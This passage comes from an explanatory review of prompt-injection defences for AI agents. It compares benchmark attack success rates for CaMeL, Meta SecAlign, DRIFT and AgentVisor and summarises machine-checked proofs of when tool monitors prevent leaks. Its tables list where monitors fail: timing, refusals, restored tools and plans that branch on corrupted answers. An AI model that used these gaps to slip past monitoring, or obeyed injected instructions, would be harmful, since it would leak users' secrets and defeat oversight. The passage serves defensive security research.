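No defence combined a low attack success rate with a high score on ordinary tasks. CaMeL and Meta SecAlign had the lowest attack success rates, but those rates make them look safer than they were. An agent can't follow malicious text it never reaches, and the CaMeL agent reached the text in at most 20 of 48 cases on AppWorld and in none on Terminal-Bench, where it also completed no ordinary tasks. Even when CaMeL reached the right place, the software connecting it to the benchmark sometimes gave it the original data without the attack. Wang and colleagues also ran CaMeL without a security policy, so they didn't test the full design.

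Meta SecAlign ran on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is much weaker than the DeepSeek model. On VitaBench, the Llama model reached the malicious text in at most 28 of 85 cases. The attack succeeded in 10 cases, which is 35.7% of those 28. The table's 11.8% is the share of all 85.

On Terminal-Bench, DRIFT had the lowest attack success rate of any defence that still let the agent complete most of its ordinary tasks. Before it reads any tool output, it writes a plan and a checklist of expected arguments, then compares each tool call with both. But it can't list values the agent has yet to look up, such as the account number on an invoice, so it leaves them unchecked.

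Wang and colleagues call their attacks adaptive, but it isn't clear whether they revised the attacks separately against each defence. If they revised them only against the undefended agent, an attacker who tailored the text to a particular defence might succeed more often.

Some newer defences, including Tool-Guard, have been tested against adaptive attackers. *SPA*, another newer defence, limits what outside text can influence, whatever its wording, but its published attack rates come from a standard attack.

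In Ying and colleagues' AgentVisor, the model that checks tool calls receives the system prompt, the user's request and a cleaned history of earlier calls, but none of the raw outside text. If it rejects a call, it tells the agent why and allows one revised call, which runs without another check.

AgentVisor stopped all seven kinds of direct attack and reduced the overall success rate to 0.65%, with an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks. Ying and colleagues used only hand-written attacks, which they consider more practical and more common than optimised ones. Their results therefore don't show how AgentVisor would perform against someone who knew how it worked and revised the attack accordingly.

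### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought to test, if they fit its assumptions. Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to analyse 25 small example agents. Claude Code helped write the proofs. The software confirmed that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but it can't confirm that the definitions describe a real product.

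The analysis compares an agent that may obey injected instructions with a reference agent that never does. Both follow the same plan, and the same monitor decides which of their calls may run. Let L(X) be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by watching agent X. The real agent O is relatively secure compared with the reference agent V if

L(O) ⊆ L(V)

An injection must not let the attacker learn anything about secrets that the normal task would not reveal. If Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar gives the attacker nothing new. If the assistant also sends a password-reset code, which the task never releases, it fails this requirement.

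This standard can be lenient. Suppose an assistant is designed to tell people whether they have guessed a code correctly. For any two codes, some guess would distinguish them, so an injection that reveals the entire code at once still counts as relatively secure. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

Dongol describes attackers along three axes:

| Axis | Possibilities |
|---|---|
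| What the attacker observes | The visible calls that the monitor allows; also their timing; also refused requests or which sources the agent reads |
| How the model follows instructions | The attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys |
| What an obeyed instruction does | Makes one call, runs a whole program, or corrupts a quarantined model's answer |

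Dongol's main result concerns a monitor that permanently removes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that this makes any plan relatively secure when each injection makes a single call and the attacker sees only the content and order of the visible calls. The model may obey any text it has read, but the schedule on which it does so must be fixed in advance and cannot depend on the secrets or the monitor's answers.

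Such a monitor would stop the invoice assistant from leaking data through the payment tool, but also from paying the invoice. It would still meet the definition, because the reference agent loses the tool too, and so would a monitor that refused every call.

The smaller examples show how the details of a defence can change the result:

| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Remove the message tool before reading untrusted text | Secure if each injection makes one call |
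| Remove it afterwards | Leaks |
| Restore it while an old email is still in the context | Leaks |
| Spotlighting | Leaks unless the model respects the markings |
| Approve a tool | Leaks |
| Approve an exact call | Secure by message content, but can leak through timing |
| Quarantined model without data tags | Leaks |
| Quarantined model with data tags | Secure, but also blocks the honest reply; can leak if the attacker sees refusals |
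| Data tags, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks |

The last case shows a weakness in tracking only data. The plan sends either 0 or 1, and neither number is private. But if a corrupted answer determines which one it sends, the choice can reveal something about the user's private notes. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent this leak by also tracking which conditions led to a value, but Dongol leaves the proof for future work.

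Dongol draws six rules from these cases. A monitor should remove risky tools no later than the first untrusted read, and control what the agent reads as well as what it calls. It should require approval of exact calls and use up any limited permissions before untrusted text arrives. It should restore a removed tool only in a fresh session, and refusals should not reveal the arguments of the refused call.

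This guarantee requires a fresh session to clear everything the model retains from untrusted text, so it doesn't hold if the agent's memory carries that text over. The proofs also exclude poisoned tool descriptions and agents that choose each action as they go. They cover only information leaks, so an assistant that pays the attacker without revealing anything new would still count as relatively secure.
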